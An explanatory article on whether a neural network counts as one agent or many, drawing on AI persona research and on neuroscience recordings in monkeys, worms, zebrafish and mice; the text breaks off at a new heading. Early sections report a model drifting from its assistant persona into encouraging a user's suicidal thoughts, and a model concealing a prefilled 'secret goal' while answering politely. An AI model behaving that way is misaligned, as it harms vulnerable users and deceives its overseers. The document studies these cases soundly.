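# Measuring whether a neural network acts as one agent or many

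## What it means to ask whether a network is one agent or many

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are trained in this way to continue text. People who use them soon start to predict what a model will do by ascribing goals to it, as they would with a colleague or a dog. An agent is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well from goals that it pursues across varied circumstances. Asking whether a network is one agent or many means asking how many such systems it amounts to. Neuroscientists face a similar question about animals, which have to eat, drink and flee with one body, and they have ways to study it by recording many neurons at once. Language models add a further difficulty, because the same network can behave like quite different characters.

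Llama 3.3 70B, a model that Meta released for anyone to download, answers coding problems and how-to questions as a careful, helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) put the same model in conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress. As the conversation went on, its internal activity moved away from the pattern associated with the assistant, and by the end the model was encouraging the user's suicidal thoughts. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, were the same in both situations.

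The contrast can also appear within a single reply. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and started its private reasoning with half a sentence about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", worked out how to keep this hidden, and then gave a polite, ordinary answer. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training gave the model such a goal. Dangerous AIs in stories often want to make paperclips, and the network probably produced a secret that would suit an AI character. What a model writes about its goals is therefore poor evidence of which goals, if any, direct it.

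### Five things one could count

Whether the two Llama conversations involve one agent or two depends on the unit. At least five are available.

| Candidate | What it is | The Llama case, counted this way |
|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | The fixed numbers that every user's conversation shares | One |
| One running conversation | The weights at work on a single transcript | Two |
| A persona | A recognisable character, with fairly stable traits and values, that a model can adopt | Two: the assistant, present in both conversations, and the character that replaces it in one of them |
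| A process inside one computation | A part of the network's activity that carries a goal of its own while the network works out the next word | Unknown from the transcripts |
| A group of running copies | Many conversations that run on the same weights, taken together | One only if the copies work towards shared ends |

A process inside one computation is the hardest of these to picture. Marks and colleagues describe competing views of where a model's agency lies. By agency they mean, roughly, having preferences about the future and acting to bring them about. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in horror fiction, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the assistant as a mask. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulator, and only the characters it simulates have goals. The "router" view is in between, with training producing a simple mechanism that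 selects which character to simulate. If training rewarded keeping users engaged, this mechanism could switch characters until one held the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even though no character in it had that goal. Marks and colleagues leave open which view is right, and a transcript in which the assistant behaves well is compatible with all of them.

Copies of a network can look like a single agent just because they are similar. A company may run the same weights in thousands of conversations at once, and the copies will share habits and preferences. But a request in one conversation has no effect on the others unless messages pass between them. Shared habits alone are therefore a weak reason to count the copies as one agent, and coordinated pursuit of a shared goal would be a better one.

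### How philosophers have chosen

Most of the philosophical debate concerns the weights, the conversation and the persona. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers holds that users talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. These states help predict behaviour as beliefs and desires do, whether or not there is a real mind behind them. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list five conditions Chalmers sets for a candidate quasi-agent. It must actually process the inputs and produce the outputs, last through the conversation, and be a single system. Its quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires must also cohere and be the ones it appears to have.

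The weights fit this list poorly. They are an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, they do not change during a conversation, and the behaviour they produce varies widely between contexts. Hardware fits no better, because an operator may send successive inputs from one conversation to servers in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip works on several conversations at once. Chalmers therefore leans towards the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on machines around the world, and takes such virtual things to be as real as everyday ones. Because some services switch between models in the middle of a conversation, Chalmers goes on to tie the interlocutor to the thread, the sequence of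 instances that each take over the conversation's context from the one before.

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, rejects all of this. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes a separate forward pass (one run through the whole network). Birch argues that only the transcript and the shared weights link one pass to the next. He considers this far too little to support anything that persists, so he calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion.

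Beckmann and Butlin reply by describing how information moves through a transformer, the design behind today's language models. For each token, the network keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and the network computes the probabilities of the next token from its final state. Each layer also computes a key and a value for the token, roughly a label and its content, and saves them in the KV cache. At a later token, attention compares that token's query with the saved keys and brings in the values whose keys match best. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier positions), and each link carries 128 numbers.

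Some of what is carried forward this way looks like a plan. In an experiment that Beckmann and Butlin cite, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude for a line to rhyme with one that ended in "grab it". Activity representing "rabbit" appeared before the model wrote the first word of the new line and steered the line towards that ending. Beckmann and Butlin found that editing the persona activity saved in the cache changed which character answered.

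Birch can still answer this. When a conversation moves to another server, the operator usually does not send the cache along. The new server rebuilds it by running the transcript through the same weights, and the result is almost identical to the original. Everything in the cache therefore follows from the transcript and the weights together, which is close to what Birch said the continuity consisted of. But Beckmann and Butlin have the stronger case on how much the transcript and weights can preserve, because a plan can last across many tokens without a reader being able to find it in the text. For anyone who hopes to measure goals from inside the network, this matters more than whether the continuity should be called a mind.

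The cache is also a reason they prefer the virtual instance to the thread. A different model cannot use the old cache, so it has to build its own with its own weights, and it may plan to end on a word other than "rabbit". They therefore count two successive minds when a conversation switches from one model to another.

In the Llama case, however, the model stays the same and the character changes. Beckmann and Butlin add two views for such cases. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the stretch of one conversation in which one persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant to a hostile character contains two minds, one after the other. On the model-persona view, all the stretches in which a given model adopts a given persona belong to one mind, even across conversations. The case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through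 his skull, counts against the instance-persona view. People generally regard him as one man who changed, and he kept his memories, just as a new persona keeps access to everything in the cache. The objection to the model-persona view is that nothing passes between two conversations, so a single mind could believe a claim in one and deny it in the other. Beckmann and Butlin judge neither objection decisive and keep both views as candidates, along with the virtual instance.

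Work from later in 2026 has shown that the candidates can easily diverge in practice. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) tested agents that keep running across sessions, each with an assigned persona. After a session resumed, an agent could continue in a way that seemed appropriate and yet identify itself as the underlying model, with words such as "I'm Claude, an AI assistant". The experiments cover one family of models on one software set-up, but they show that an agent can continue a conversation without keeping its persona. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) separates the persona from the individual, because two systems can have the same functional self and still be two candidates for moral concern. *The Artificial Self* (2026) argues that an AI's boundary can coherently be drawn in many places, including around the instance, the model or the persona.

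Argument alone probably won't identify one correct unit. But the running conversation is a practical place to start measuring, because researchers can record the network's activity from the first token to the last. They can then treat personas as states that this activity may enter and leave.

### Three hypotheses about internal activity

Within one conversation, or one animal, goals could organise activity in three ways. Under a *persistent single goal state*, one internal state directs behaviour and stays the same across contexts. Under *switching*, several goal states are possible, but only one directs behaviour at a time. Under *simultaneous competition*, several goal-carrying processes are active at once, and each influences the output.

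A choice between two tasks shows how these differ. Suppose a language model is given a list of English words, half followed by their French translations and half repeated in capital letters. The next word is "house". Over many runs, the model answers "maison" half the time and "HOUSE" the other half.

If the network has a single persistent goal state, some part of its activity would look the same on every run. That state might direct the model towards whatever answer the user would accept, with translating and capitalising as two means to that end. Disturbing it should affect both tasks together. If the network switches between goals, the activity on any one run would match the pattern for either translating or capitalising. Both patterns would appear over many runs, but no single run would contain both at full strength. If the goals compete simultaneously, both patterns would be present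 in the same run, and weakening one should increase the other's influence. The answers would be half French and half capitals in all three cases, so the hypotheses have to concern internal activity.

A system can act as one agent at one level and as many at another. For example, a person with a single steady ambition may still waver between two ways of getting to work.

*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) reports an experiment close to this example. GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B were given prompts that mixed examples of several tasks in random order, with 20 examples of each. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before one of them becomes the output, so the experimenters could see how much probability each task's answer received. In all four sets of tasks, every model gave appreciable probability to the answers of at least two tasks. The probabilities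 were uneven, and some tasks received almost none despite having just as many examples. This seems to favour simultaneous competition, since a single computation gave probability to the answers of more than one task. But a task is much narrower than a goal, and a network whose only goal is to predict text well should divide its probabilities in the same way when it is uncertain which task comes next.

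### Activity as a path through a space

To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers need a way to describe the activity of thousands of units together. They usually use a state space, which has one axis for each neuron or unit. The activity at one moment is a point in this space, and activity over time is a path. Population dynamics is the study of such paths. For a language model, the axes are the dimensions of the residual stream at a chosen layer.

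Nobody can picture a space with thousands of axes, so researchers usually begin with principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction has an eigenvalue, which equals the variance along it. Often a few directions account for most of the variance, so researchers can plot the paths along those.

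A long dispute about monkeys shows why this is useful. The review *Should I stay or should I go?* describes a classic experiment in which a monkey saw two opposite targets and had to wait for a cue before reaching to one of them. Activity in the dorsal premotor cortex, an area that prepares movements, represented both directions at first. After the cue, one representation grew stronger and the other faded, as would be expected if the two were competing simultaneously. But the early recordings came from single electrodes, and the researchers had averaged them over many trials.

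Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, recorded many neurons at once in two macaques so that they could examine single trials. They reduced the activity to ten dimensions with PCA. They used trials with one target to locate the plan for each direction in that space, then measured how close the activity came to each plan when two targets were on the screen. The real activity resembled simulated data with one plan at a time, which fell near one plan, rather than simulated data with two plans at once, which fell near both. In the two monkeys, 84% and 87% of the simulated two-plan states exceeded the cut-off on an index of double planning, compared with 6% and 3% of the real states.

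When Dekleva and colleagues averaged over trials, their own data also seemed to contain two plans. They attributed this to a possible bias. If a monkey nearly always prepares for the right-hand target first and changes its plan only when the cue points left, the standard test on averaged data will indicate two plans even though the monkey held only one at a time. The same error can occur with any system that switches, because an average over switches resembles a blend.

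The dispute is still open. *Action planning and control under uncertainty emerge through a desirability-driven competition* defends parallel plans and points out that reaction times rise when a reach heads for the space between two targets, which single-plan accounts do not explain well. Even if premotor cortex holds only a single plan, competition could still occur elsewhere in the brain.

Probes and steering are two further tools common in work on language models. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read some quantity, such as which task is under way, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In steering, researchers change the activations along a chosen direction and observe how behaviour changes. Lu and colleagues did this along their Assistant Axis, the direction that separates a model's default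 assistant from its other roles. Steering can establish that a direction affects behaviour, but a goal that appears after a large change to the activations may have been inactive before it.

### Why counting dimensions does not count goals

It is tempting to go straight from PCA to an answer. If activity varies along one main direction, the thought runs, there is one controller, and if it varies along many there are many. The standard way to put a number on this is the participation ratio, a count of the directions that effectively carry the variance. With eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it is

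(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

For eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1, the square of the sum is 10² = 100 and the sum of the squares is 64 + 1 + 1 = 66. The ratio is 100 ÷ 66, or about 1.5, because one of the three directions has most of the variance. For eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 9 ÷ 3 = 3.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that small samples push the measure down, so without a correction, a short recording from few neurons will make the brain look simpler than it is. Under fairly mild assumptions, one divided by the measured ratio is about 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ, where P is the number of stimuli, Q the number of recorded neurons and γ the true value. With 100 stimuli, 100 neurons and a true value of 100, the measured ratio would be about 33. The paper offers a corrected estimator.

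Even a perfect estimate would not give the number of goals, as an example with two dips shows. A ball sits on a track whose height at position x is (x² − 1)², so the track has dips at x = −1 and x = +1 and a hump between them at 0. The ball's position represents the state of the network, which pursues one goal near −1 and a rival goal near +1. If the ball is pushed from +1 to 0.3, it rolls back to +1, but if it is pushed to −0.3, it rolls into the other dip. Each dip, together with the slopes that lead into it, is a basin of attraction, a region towards which activity returns after a small push. Beckmann and Butlin call such a region privileged, meaning that activity tends to end up there, and sticky, meaning that activity resists leaving.

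Both goals lie on the x axis, the goal dimension, which separates activity preceding the pursuit of one goal from activity preceding the pursuit of the other. If we add noise with a variance of 0.01 along x and along each of two other axes, a network that spends half its time in each dip has eigenvalues of 1.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and a participation ratio of about 1.04. A network that never leaves the dip at +1 has only the noise, which is equal in all three directions, so its ratio is 3, higher than that of the network with two rival goals.

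Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, found something close to this landscape in recordings from two monkeys. The monkeys judged whether a checkerboard had more red or more green squares and touched a target on the left or the right to report their answer. The researchers assumed that a single hidden variable drove the neurons and that it tended to move downhill on a landscape, with random noise added. They then fitted the landscape's shape to the data. It sloped smoothly towards the correct choice and had one barrier in front of the wrong one, so errors occurred when noise carried the activity over the barrier. They did not use the monkeys' choices in the fit, but the recovered variable predicted those choices with a median accuracy of 90% in one monkey and 73% in the other, where guessing would give 50%. Left and right are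 rival actions, however, and a lasting goal such as finding food may work differently.

Genkin and colleagues also found that the path of a decision bent through many directions in the state space, because each neuron responded to this one variable along its own curve. The first three principal components accounted for 56.0%, 26.8% and 5.2% of the variance, which implies a participation ratio between 2.5 and 2.6, even though the decision between two options varied along a single line.

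## Whole-brain recordings in worms and fish: what low-dimensional activity shows

The monkey recordings covered one small area of a large brain, so they could have missed a competing process elsewhere. That is much less likely in the roundworm *C. elegans*, because researchers can record most of the neurons in its head at once. The worm is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, 188 of them in the head. At first sight, the recordings seem to show a single controller, because the activity of more than a hundred neurons repeatedly follows one loop.

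### How the recordings work

Calcium enters a neuron when it becomes active. Researchers breed worms whose neurons make GCaMP, a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, and film the glow through a microscope that scans the head slice by slice. Nguyen, Shipley and colleagues (2015), in *Whole-brain calcium imaging with cellular resolution in freely behaving C. elegans*, imaged 40 slices of the head five times a second while a motorised stage kept the crawling worm in view. They picked out 78 of the 181 neurons they expected to see in one worm, and 68 in another. Since movement alone can change the brightness of an image, their worms also carried a red protein that does not react to calcium. In the neurons that tracked behaviour best, the average correlation with behaviour was 0.50 for the calcium signal and 0.13 for the red signal.

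Calcium is an indirect and rather slow measure of neural activity. Most of these studies place the sensor in the cell's nucleus, which makes neighbouring neurons easier to tell apart but misses signals confined to a neuron's branches. The recordings are also short, usually under 20 minutes, whereas an animal's needs can change over hours.

### A loop of motor commands

In *Global Brain Dynamics Embed the Motor Command Sequence of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Kato, Kaplan and colleagues (2015) held five worms still in constant surroundings and recorded 107 to 131 neurons in each for 18 minutes. They ran PCA on how fast each neuron's signal rose or fell, rather than on its level. The first three components accounted for 65% of the variance. The first component came mainly from two opposed groups of neurons, one active when worms crawl forwards and the other when they crawl backwards. The activity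 followed a loop along these three components, always in the same direction.

A worm that cannot move shows no behaviour to compare with the loop, so Kato and colleagues filmed selected neurons in worms that were free to crawl. The signal of one neuron, RIM, rose in about 90% of reversals and at no other time. Matches like this let them label each stretch of the loop as a motor command: crawl forwards, slow down, reverse, turn towards the belly or the back, and crawl forwards again. Crawling worms carry out these steps in the same order. The loop splits in two at the turn, and each pass takes one branch. It also splits at the reversal, although nobody knew that worms had two kinds of reversal.

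When Kato and colleagues switched the oxygen level between 4% and 21%, the loop kept its shape, and only how often the activity was on the reversal stretch changed. They also silenced AVA, a pair of neurons that carries reversal commands out of the head. Freely moving worms stopped reversing, and 32 of 47 turns came after a long slowdown or pause in place of the reversal. In immobilised worms, the loop continued almost unchanged, so AVA is one member of a coordinated group and the loop does not depend on it.

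In terms of the three hypotheses, this is switching, but between actions. A worm may reverse to search for food or to escape something harmful, and the loop would look the same in either case.

### The same loop in different neurons

Brennan and Proekt (2019), in *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands*, reanalysed the five recordings to test whether the five worms' loops were organised in the same way. Only 15 neurons could be identified with certainty in every worm. Although the worms were genetically identical, most of these neurons showed consistent differences in activity between worms during at least one type of movement. PCA on a common set of axes showed no meaningful structure. A decoder built from four worms detected the start of a reversal in the fifth no better than chance.

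Brennan and Proekt then described the activity with two variables: which of two loops it was on and how far round that loop it had travelled. They estimated from the data how the activity tends to move over about a third of a second, and used these estimates to simulate it over longer periods. They tested the simulation on recordings of 11 worms from another study, which had only 8 to 13 identified neurons in common with the recordings of the original five. The simulation forecast when a reversal would give way to forward crawling, up to 30 seconds ahead, and the forecast and observed times had a correlation of 0.74. Forecasts based only on how long reversals usually last were less accurate.

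So the same dynamics can run on units that behave differently in each individual, and a neuron-by-neuron comparison would have missed what the worms had in common. This is encouraging for work on artificial networks, where the same unit seldom has the same role in two training runs. The simulation also suggests that the worm's next command is largely settled while the two loops are far apart, but depends more on chance where they run close together. Brennan and Proekt suspect that sensory input also plays a larger part there.

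### Worms that can move

The review *Sensorimotor integration in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports similar correlations among the same classes of neuron in crawling worms as in immobilized ones, so the coordinated activity is not a by-product of holding worms still. But three components leave out much of the activity recorded in freely moving animals.

Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, recorded about 143 head neurons in each of 14 worms as they explored sparse food for 16 minutes. The first three principal components explained 42% of the variance, and explaining 75% took 18. The 42% is not directly comparable with Kato's 65%, which was calculated from rates of change of neural activity, but activity that needs 18 components is hard to describe as a single loop.

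Atanas and colleagues fitted a model to predict each neuron's activity from the worm's velocity, head bend and feeding rate. About 59% of the neurons encoded at least one of these, and roughly a third of those encoded several. Some neurons reflected current behavior, while others averaged velocity over tens of seconds. A simple decoder could use neural activity to recover the worm's velocity 20 seconds earlier, but could not predict its future velocity. Brennan and Proekt's 30-second forecasts may therefore depend partly on their worms being still, with no changing surroundings to interrupt the cycle. The two studies also predicted different things, and the time left in a reversal is easier to forecast than velocity at every moment.

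The relation between neurons and behaviour also changed over time. When Atanas and colleagues fitted their model separately to the first and second halves of a recording, about 31% of the behaviour-encoding neurons had changed what they encoded (24% in a second strain). Many neurons often changed together. To provoke such a change, the researchers heated the agar around a worm's head by 10 °C for one second. The worms fed less and reversed more for minutes afterwards, and 35% of the behaviour-encoding neurons changed their encoding at the time of the heating. Four types of neuron that had been active in bursts during feeding continued to burst after the heating, but without the feeding.

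A probe for feeding, trained on those four types before the pulse, would falsely indicate feeding afterwards. A probe for a goal could fail in the same way when a network enters a new state, and the failure could look like a change of goal.

### A fish that alternates between hunting and exploring

Hunting is a better stand-in for a goal than crawling backwards. Marques, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Internal state dynamics shape brainwide activity and foraging behaviour*, recorded activity across the brains of zebrafish larvae, which have about 100,000 neurons, as the fish swam freely among live prey. The sessions lasted 50 to 80 minutes, according to Harvard Gazette's *Helping to uncover the mechanism controlling brain states* (2019).

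The fish switched spontaneously between a hunting state, in which they stayed in a small area, and an exploring state, in which they travelled further and hunted little. A group of cells in the dorsal raphe, a small cluster at the base of the brain connected to most of the rest, remained active throughout the hunting state. Their activity rose sharply at the start and declined over five to eight minutes. In the exploring state, even hungry fish routinely ignored prey, and they were more likely to miss when they did attack.

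Of the animals in this section, these fish show switching most clearly. The same fish in the same tank held different priorities for minutes at a time, and an internal signal tracked the change. As with the two dips in a track, the competing priorities lie along a single line, in this case the strength of the raphe signal, but the hunting state fades without needing a push.

The fish may still be one agent at a higher level. Marques's group suspects that it alternates between the two states to balance eating against the risk of being eaten, in which case both states would serve survival. The recordings don't rule this out.

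### From low dimension to one controller

The worm's low-dimensional loop is weaker evidence for a single controller than it looks, because one goal or ten could produce the same loop. A worm can't crawl forwards and backwards at once, so its motor system has to settle on one direction however many goals compete earlier on. In a brain where most neurons carry information about movement, that direction will dominate the variance.

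PCA is also badly suited to finding a single persistent goal state. It subtracts each neuron's average activity before measuring variance, so a goal state that held steady for the whole recording would contribute nothing to the components.

**The shared signal may be movement or arousal.** A neuron that follows velocity may be driving the movement, receiving a copy of the command, or responding to feedback from the body, and Atanas and colleagues could not tell which. Kato's immobilised worms are good evidence against feedback, since the loop continued without movement. They do not rule out copied commands, which could spread a decision across the head even if most neurons played no part in making it. Atanas and colleagues also subtracted everything that behaviour explained and found leftover activity that might reflect sensation or internal states. But the subtraction would also remove any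 goal that showed up directly in movement. In zebrafish, *Whole-brain neural substrates of behavioral variability in the larval zebrafish* found signals about the direction of the next turn spread across the brain. It attributes them to pattern-generating circuits interacting with the fish's internal state and recent experience, and describes a single generator as an unlikely source.

**A simple task limits the dimension that can appear.** Gao and Ganguli derived a rough bound on this dimension. If a task varies along one quantity, such as the direction of a reach, and neural activity changes substantially only every 60°, a full circle allows about six dimensions, even in a recording of a million neurons. A measured dimension close to the bound probably reflects the task, while one far below it suggests that the network itself restricts the activity. Worms also have a small repertoire. In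 *Dimensionality and Dynamics in the Behavior of C. elegans* (2008), Stephens, Johnson-Kerner and colleagues found that four dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in worms' body shapes. Kato kept the surroundings constant in the main recordings, and Atanas's worms neither laid eggs nor defecated during recording. An experiment in which two needs never conflict cannot show how the brain handles such a conflict.

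**Smooth signals can make PCA produce patterns.** Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a warning from Shinn that the patterns PCA finds can mislead, however simple they look. Random walks are a good illustration. Let the signal of each neuron drift up or down at random, with no neuron influencing any other. In a long recording of many such neurons, component number k holds a share of the variance equal to

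6 ÷ (π² × k²).

The first three components explain 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. Their total of 83% is more than Kato found in real worms. Over time, these components look like smooth waves of half a cycle, one cycle and one and a half cycles. Plotting them against each other produces an orderly path even though the system has no coordination.

The worm's loop withstands this objection well. Kato and colleagues analysed rates of change, which in a random walk are independent noise. Each of the hundred or so components would then explain about 1% of the variance. Their five recordings contained 121 rises and 123 falls of the cycle, far too many for a slow artefact. They also found the same branches without PCA, by grouping the times at which neurons' activity rose and fell. Brennan and Proekt's forecasts for new worms are even stronger evidence, because an artefact of one data set should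 not predict events in another. For cases without such evidence, researchers can use a control that Elsayed and Cunningham proposed in 2017. They generate artificial data with the same smoothness and correlations between neurons as the real data, and check whether the pattern appears there too.

**The measured dimension can keep growing with the number of neurons.** Chun's correction for small samples assumes a true dimension, which large brains may not have. In 2019 Stringer and colleagues reported that the variance of successive components in mouse visual cortex falls roughly as 1/n, so the tenth has about a tenth of the variance of the first. At that rate, the participation ratio is about 16 for 100 components and 58 for 10,000, and it keeps growing as components are added. In 2024 Manley and colleagues recorded up to a million neurons in mouse cortex, and the dimension was still rising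 with the number of neurons.

A low count of activity patterns may only mean that researchers sampled too few units. This is a serious problem for mice and language models, but it matters less for the worm because little of its nervous system remains unrecorded. Atanas and colleagues recorded about three-quarters of the head neurons. *Nested Neuronal Dynamics Orchestrate a Behavioral Hierarchy across Timescales* extended the imaging to the nerve cord and tail in five immobilised worms and found a low-dimensional pattern very similar to the one in the head. A high count would not point to many controllers either, since a single goal pursued in a rich environment would also involve many patterns of activity.

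### What stimulation adds

Brennan and Proekt could reproduce the timing of the worm's behaviour about as well from AVA alone as from all 15 neurons. But the loop continued when Kato and colleagues silenced AVA, so AVA isn't needed to keep it running. As with probes, only an intervention can show whether activity that carries information about a process also controls it.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated neurons throughout the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. They activated one neuron every 30 seconds, using a spot of light about the size of a single cell. In 113 immobilised worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 of the tested pairs, about 6%, passed their strict test for a reliable effect of one neuron on the other. Activity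 can therefore be coordinated across the head even though most neurons have no detectable effect on most others.

Wiring diagrams were a poor guide to these effects. Many pairs joined by a synapse showed no reliable response. The neuron RID affected several types of neuron that it has no direct connection to, by releasing small proteins that diffuse between cells. In mutant worms in which this kind of release is defective, the responses shrank or disappeared. The measured effects also predicted the correlations in spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. The predictions were best when Randi and colleagues drove a particular six neurons in their simulation. Some neurons thus contribute far more than others to the shared activity, which PCA could not have shown.

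Later analyses suggest that the single loop may not be a single mechanism. According to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, researchers have divided Randi's map into six communities of neurons. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, a simulated group of core neurons came to rest when it received no input, with the forward neurons more active than the reversal neurons. If real worms resemble this model, the loop needs input from outside the core group. However, neither the loop nor the communities should be counted as goals.

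Randi's map also has limits. The engineered worms were sluggish, stimulating one neuron at a time cannot reveal effects that need several neurons together, and the experiment did not compare internal states. To separate the hypotheses about goals, researchers would have to push the activity from one goal state towards another and observe what the animal then pursues. Work on hungry and thirsty mice comes closer to this by locating a goal dimension, and an artificial agent has steered worms by stimulating their neurons.

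In *Serotonergic modulation of motor subspace dynamics drives a sleep-independent quiescent state*, Qi, Chai and colleagues used light to activate the serotonin neurons of the dorsal raphe in zebrafish for five minutes at a time. The fish almost stopped swimming and hardly ever fled from sudden sounds. They were not asleep, because they kept their balance and still caught up on sleep later. Their brains responded to the sounds in the usual pattern, and the main change was in activity related to movement. Swimming and escape recovered after the light went off.

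The stillness fits the hunting state that Marques and colleagues described, in which fish also move less. But moving less is only part of hunting, and Qi and colleagues tested responses to sound, not prey. They also activated the serotonin neurons as a group, whereas only a subset of raphe cells tracked hunting. So the raphe can change the state of much of the brain, but it is uncertain whether it can give a fish the goal of hunting.

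The switch may begin outside neurons. *Astrocyte-induced internal state transitions reshape brainwide sensory, integrative, and motor computations* (2026) traced another brain-wide change of state to astrocytes, supporting cells that most whole-brain recordings leave out. Calcium in these cells rose while animals swam without moving forward, and interventions showed that astrocyte activity was necessary and sufficient for the change.

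## Hungry and thirsty mice: one goal state under two competing needs

Two mouse studies from the same Stanford University laboratories come closer to testing goals directly. In both, the researchers controlled what the animals needed, recorded neurons in many brain regions, and then artificially switched on one need. The first study dealt only with thirst.

### A thirst signal across the brain

Allen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, trained thirsty mice to lick a spout for water when they smelled one odour (Go) and to ignore another (No-Go). A mouse did this for a couple of hundred trials, until it had drunk enough and stopped responding. The researchers then gave it several dozen more trials. They recorded with Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles lined with electrodes that pick up the electrical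 spikes of nearby neurons. In 87 sessions with 21 mice, they recorded 23,881 neurons in 34 regions. Each session used one probe and recorded about 255 neurons at a time, so the brain-wide picture combines data from many sessions.

In a thirsty mouse, the Go odour set off activity that began in olfactory areas within about 150 milliseconds and reached every recorded region within about 300. The first lick came at about 860 milliseconds. In a sated mouse, the same odour caused only a brief response in many regions, and the mouse didn't lick.

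In the second before the odour arrived, 35% of the neurons already fired at different rates depending on whether the mouse was thirsty or sated. Allen and colleagues found the direction in state space that best separated the two conditions and called it the State mode. Activity along it stayed nearly constant throughout a trial, and its level determined whether the odour led to action.

Mice in this task are always thirsty early and sated late, so the State mode might only have tracked time or tiredness. To check, the researchers used light to activate thirst neurons in the subfornical organ, a small structure that monitors the body's fluid balance. Sated mice started working for water again. Activity along the State mode moved back towards its level in thirsty mice, and the Go odour again triggered activity across the brain. These changes reversed when the light went off, which neither time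 nor tiredness would explain.

While stimulation induced artificial thirst in sated mice, decoders trained on natural thirst and satiety classified activity in the orbitofrontal cortex as thirsty but activity in the medial prefrontal and retrosplenial cortex as still sated. The mice drank anyway, so one brain may contain two conflicting signals about the body's needs while only one of them governs behaviour. These regional results are tentative because each rests on one to three recordings.

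Allen and colleagues could not tell whether the State mode is specific to thirst or reflects a more general readiness to act, because their experiment offered only water. Offering food as well can separate the two possibilities, and it also creates the conflict that the worm and fish recordings lacked.

### Long runs of the same choice

Aristotle asked whether a person equally hungry and thirsty, standing midway between food and drink, would be stuck there. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this problem on 15 mice in 22 sessions. They restricted each mouse's food and water, then clamped its head in front of two spouts at equal distances from its mouth, one for water and one for liquid food. After a Go odour, the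 direction of the mouse's first lick determined whether it received a drop of food or water, about five microlitres in either case. A third of the odours were No-Go, and the pause between trials varied from two to eight seconds. The mice continued for hundreds of trials, until they wanted neither food nor water.

The mice chose the same reward, food or water, many times in a row and then abruptly switched to the other, repeatedly within a session. This matched none of the three strategies the researchers had considered. In the first, a mouse puts one need first, for example by eating until it is full and only then drinking. In the second, it compares its needs, corrects the larger deficit until the two are equal, and then alternates at regular intervals. In the third, it chooses at random each time.

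When the two needs were roughly balanced, Richman and colleagues found that a food choice followed a food choice with a probability of 0.93, and a water choice followed a water choice with a probability of 0.91. The average length of a run follows from these numbers. Call the repeat probability p and the average run length L. Every run contains at least one choice. With probability p the run continues, and if the chance of switching never changes, what remains is on average as long as a whole new run. So

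L = 1 + p × L, which gives L = 1 ÷ (1 − p).

The expected run length is 1 ÷ 0.07, or about 14 choices, for food and 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11, for water. A mouse choosing at random in the same overall proportions would have runs of only about two.

The formula assumes that a mouse is as likely to switch after three choices of the same kind as after thirty. A sequence like this, in which only the latest choice affects the next, is called a Markov process, and its run lengths vary widely. At a repeat probability of 0.93, 7% of food runs end after one choice and 11% last more than 30. The observed run lengths fitted this kind of distribution. A mouse that switched whenever the other deficit became larger would have produced more regular runs.

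The thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the more often it chose water. But its previous choice predicted its next one better than its needs did, and the probability of repeating a choice generally stayed above 80% even when the opposing need was greater. Richman and colleagues measured each need by how much more food or water the mouse went on to consume before it stopped. This is a reasonable measure of appetite, though it is based on later behaviour, not the state of the body at the time.

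The runs could have had simpler causes. The researchers salted the food so that it would not quench thirst, and this might have driven the mice to the water spout after eating. However, the amount of food in one run did not predict the amount of water in the next. The mice might also have kept licking in one direction out of habit. In a second version of the task, six freely moving mice had to press a lever on one side of a chamber and collect the reward on the other, passing through the centre each time. They still made long runs, averaging about ten rewards.

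### Reading the goal before the choice

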